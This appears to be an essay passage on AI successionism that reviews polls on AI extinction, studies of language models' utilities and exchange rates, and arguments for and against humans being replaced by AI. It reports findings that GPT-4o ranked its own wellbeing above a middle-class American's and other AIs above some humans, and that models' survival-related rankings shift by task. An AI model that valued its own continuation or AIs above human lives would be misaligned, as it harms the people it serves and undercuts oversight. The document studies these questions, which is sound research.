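The preference for humans may be partly learned. In a 2021 paper, Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues asked children aged five to nine, and adults, whom to save from danger. Almost all the adults chose one human over a hundred dogs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Children may know more dogs than adults, or understand less about what a person loses by dying. Still, the result is evidence against a strong preference for humans being fixed at birth.

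In an earlier paper, Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber found that people who scored high on a scale of speciesism also tended to score higher on racism and sexism. But attitudes can go together without being equally wrong. People who are strict about punctuality may also tend to be strict about sexual morals, and that wouldn't show whether it is wrong to be late.

### What pollsters have asked about AI

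Polls about AI and extinction mostly ask what people expect to happen, not what they would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

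"Don't care" is too strong a description of this quarter of voters, because a voter who worries about her rent and her mother's cancer treatment has already used up her two issues. Coleman and colleagues similarly found that people call extinction extremely important until they have to rank it against healthcare. The poll also doesn't show that these voters would be content for machines to replace humanity.

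The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of American adults worry that advanced AI will probably do significant harm to humanity if developers build it without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. This question also takes harm to humanity as the danger, but a successionist could agree that the harm is likely and still think the result worth it.

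The best-known survey of AI researchers has a similar limitation. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 of them to divide 100 per cent among five possible effects of advanced AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median researcher gave 5 per cent to the worst category. The question gave human extinction as an example of that category, so a researcher who would welcome worthy successors had no natural way to say so. To learn how common that view is, someone would have to describe a future like B to AI researchers and ask them anonymously whether they would choose it.

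### AI models as judges

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to choose between outcomes, some good for humans and others good for AIs. They gave 23 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions and told them to answer only "A" or "B". One pair contrasted saving a child from a terminal illness with saving the data that make up an OpenAI model from permanent deletion. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because models with no clear preference often pick the first option every time, or the second.

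From the answers they worked out a *utility* for each outcome, a number that stands for how strongly a model favours it. They treated each utility as slightly random, with an average μ and a variance σ<sup>2</sup>. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the numbers that best reproduce the actual choices. If no set of numbers fits, the model's preferences are incoherent.

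The fit was good for the larger models, which seldom preferred x to y, y to z, and then z to x. The chance that three outcomes formed such a cycle was below 1 per cent for the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues compared how AI models value different people and AIs by measuring the utility the models assigned to saving N lives from some group, or to giving some individual N years of healthy life. They fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to these utilities and used it to calculate *exchange rates*, the ratios between quantities that have equal utility. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued roughly 10 American lives the same as 1 Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives the same as the life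 of 1 atheist. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

These ratios are less alarming than they sound. If two groups have the same a, a rate of 10 to 1 means that their values of b differ by a × ln(10), or 2.3a. Saving ten people instead of one from the same group also adds 2.3a, as does saving a hundred instead of ten. On such a curve, value doesn't rise in proportion to the number of lives, as it would for someone who adds up welfare, and a future with 100 billion happy beings would be worth only slightly more than one with 10 billion.

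Giving a model only two permitted answers also prevents it from rating the lives as equally valuable. When other researchers let GPT-4o choose a neutral option, it consistently rated lives as equal regardless of nationality. A critic who reworded the original question found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. He worried that the models were treating the options as news from which they could infer other things about the world. Mazeika's team had anticipated part of this problem and specified that the people saved would otherwise die, so that the quality of a country's hospitals wouldn't affect the answers.

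A comment on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, an essay that applies the method to newer models, quotes Mazeika as saying that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when a model reasons before it answers. People also reject some of their first reactions after a moment's thought, and few would want to be judged by those alone. But a model's first reactions are still worth knowing about, because an AI that makes thousands of quick decisions a day might act on them.

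### Do the models' preferences last?

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held despite translation into seven languages, spelling mistakes and long passages of irrelevant computer code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made a more important change by varying the model's task. They gave five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices among 50 outcomes. In some versions, the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In another, it got only the question.

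The broad order hardly changed. Saving lives generally ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. But on average across the models, 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about two and a half times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equivalent to a human life could nearly double from one task to another.

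Rankings of outcomes involving animal welfare, human life and the AI's own survival were among the least stable across tasks, and these subjects matter most for succession. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none for the other tasks. But in three of the five models, the outcomes concerning the AI's own survival kept the same order among themselves in every task, and only their position relative to other outcomes changed.

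Trhlik and colleagues conclude that any description of a model's values should say what task the model was doing. They leave open whether the task changes what the model prefers or only its guess about what the user wants to read. Coleman and colleagues found that humans aren't perfectly consistent either. But a person who ranked human lives one way in an essay and another way in a video would at least feel some pressure to explain the difference.

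Models also don't always act as their hypothetical choices suggest. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the AI researchers Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by offering them outcomes the models preferred, and found no reliable effect. The paper also cites evidence that different models profess nearly identical values, much more alike than people's, but often don't act on them.

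This similarity may be only weak evidence that the models' judgments are right. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect that the cause is training on overlapping text. If so, checking one model's answer against another's is a little like Wittgenstein's example of buying a second copy of the morning paper to confirm what the first one said.

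A model's owners can also change its judgments by retraining it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to imitate a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Another language model played the citizens, using census profiles, so the experiment didn't align the model with actual human values. But it shows how easily a company could train a model to endorse humanity's survival or its replacement, and neither endorsement would give humans a reason to agree.

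### Why successionism appeals to people who build AI

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, examines why people hold successionist views and sets aside whether those views are true. Kulveit uses *meme* to mean an idea that spreads from mind to mind, and some ideas spread because they relieve discomfort.

Kulveit thinks AI developers feel the strain of building something they believe is dangerous, may be sad that machines will outdo everything they are proud of, and don't want to be on the losing side of history. Successionism is one story that relieves these tensions, and "it's better if the good guys build it first" is another.

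Kulveit argues that successionists build their case from ideas that were already popular. Contempt for humans makes their loss easier to accept. Successionists draw on the struggle against racism to call a preference for humans bigoted, and they describe AIs as children, which makes replacement sound like inheritance. Kulveit adds that chatbots can now spread such ideas too, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious may win more sympathy and attention from its users.

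Kulveit supports this account with quotations rather than measurements. His account predicts that the pressure to believe in succession grows as people get closer to the development of advanced AI, both in time and in their social circle. Researchers could test this by asking engineers in AI companies and engineers elsewhere the same questions, then asking them again after some had changed jobs. If those who left the AI companies soon lost their enthusiasm for successors, that would support his explanation.

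Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that one could write nearly the same essay about people who fear AI. Another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that these people enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. A third reader wondered whether his own pessimism was comfortable because more bad news could hardly hurt him and his own failures would matter little.

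Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the ideas surrounding AI doom. He still thought comfort explains more in the case of successionism, because ethics is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and because almost no philosophers endorse the versions he describes. But Derek Shiller defended replacement in a philosophy journal, with arguments that don't depend on anyone's wish to be a hero. And if ethics is so hard that people can find impressive reasons for whatever suits them, so can those who defend humanity.

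### Does the same suspicion fall on attachment to humanity?

Three facts easily explain why humans would favour humans whether or not humans deserve it. Natural selection rewarded people who looked after relatives and allies. The children who would save several dogs before one person grow up among adults who would not, and may learn to favour humans from them. Any human who judges between humanity and its successors also belongs to one of the two sides.

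Fear of death may also contribute. According to *terror management theory*, developed in the 1980s, people cope with knowing they will die by identifying with something that will outlast them. Humanity would be an obvious choice. But Many Labs 4, a collaboration of many laboratories, repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, in which thinking about death was supposed to make people more protective of their country, and found no such effect. The theory could also explain why some people welcome AI successors. The AI company employee who told Sigal Samuel that the human spirit would live on in machines seems to have found the same comfort in them.

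Whether such explanations undermine a view depends on what the person believes, as with the evolutionary explanation of a mother's love. Someone who thinks that humans matter more than any successor could, and that every intelligent being ought to agree, should worry that she would probably think so even if it were false. A psychological explanation is much less of a threat to someone who wants humanity to continue because she loves it. The same distinction applies to successionists. An engineer who merely prefers machines isn't making a mistake that Kulveit could expose. But most successionists also say that other people ought to make way, and a claim about what everybody ought to do needs support other than its appeal to the person making it.

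### What a better survey could settle

A researcher could ask people to rate the five imagined futures while varying how happy the successors in B are. If people rated A above B by the same margin however happy the successors were, that would suggest an attachment to humanity that the successors' happiness doesn't offset. A survey could also test Kulveit's assertion that most humans want their children to inherit the future.

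Those who think human values are what people would want after reflection need more than people's first answers. The political scientist James Fishkin has run *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, spends a weekend questioning experts and arguing in small groups, and then answers again. If most participants still preferred A after such a weekend, and again a year later, a defender of human values would have better evidence of what her standard implies than any survey has yet provided. If half the participants changed their minds whenever the wording changed, she would have to admit that the standard doesn't yet give a clear answer.

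For a moral realist, these results would matter only to the extent that people are good at detecting moral truth, and no survey can measure that unless its designers already know which moral views are true. A poll in ancient Athens would probably have found most citizens content with slavery. It would have accurately reported what those citizens valued, but the slaves could still have been right to object.
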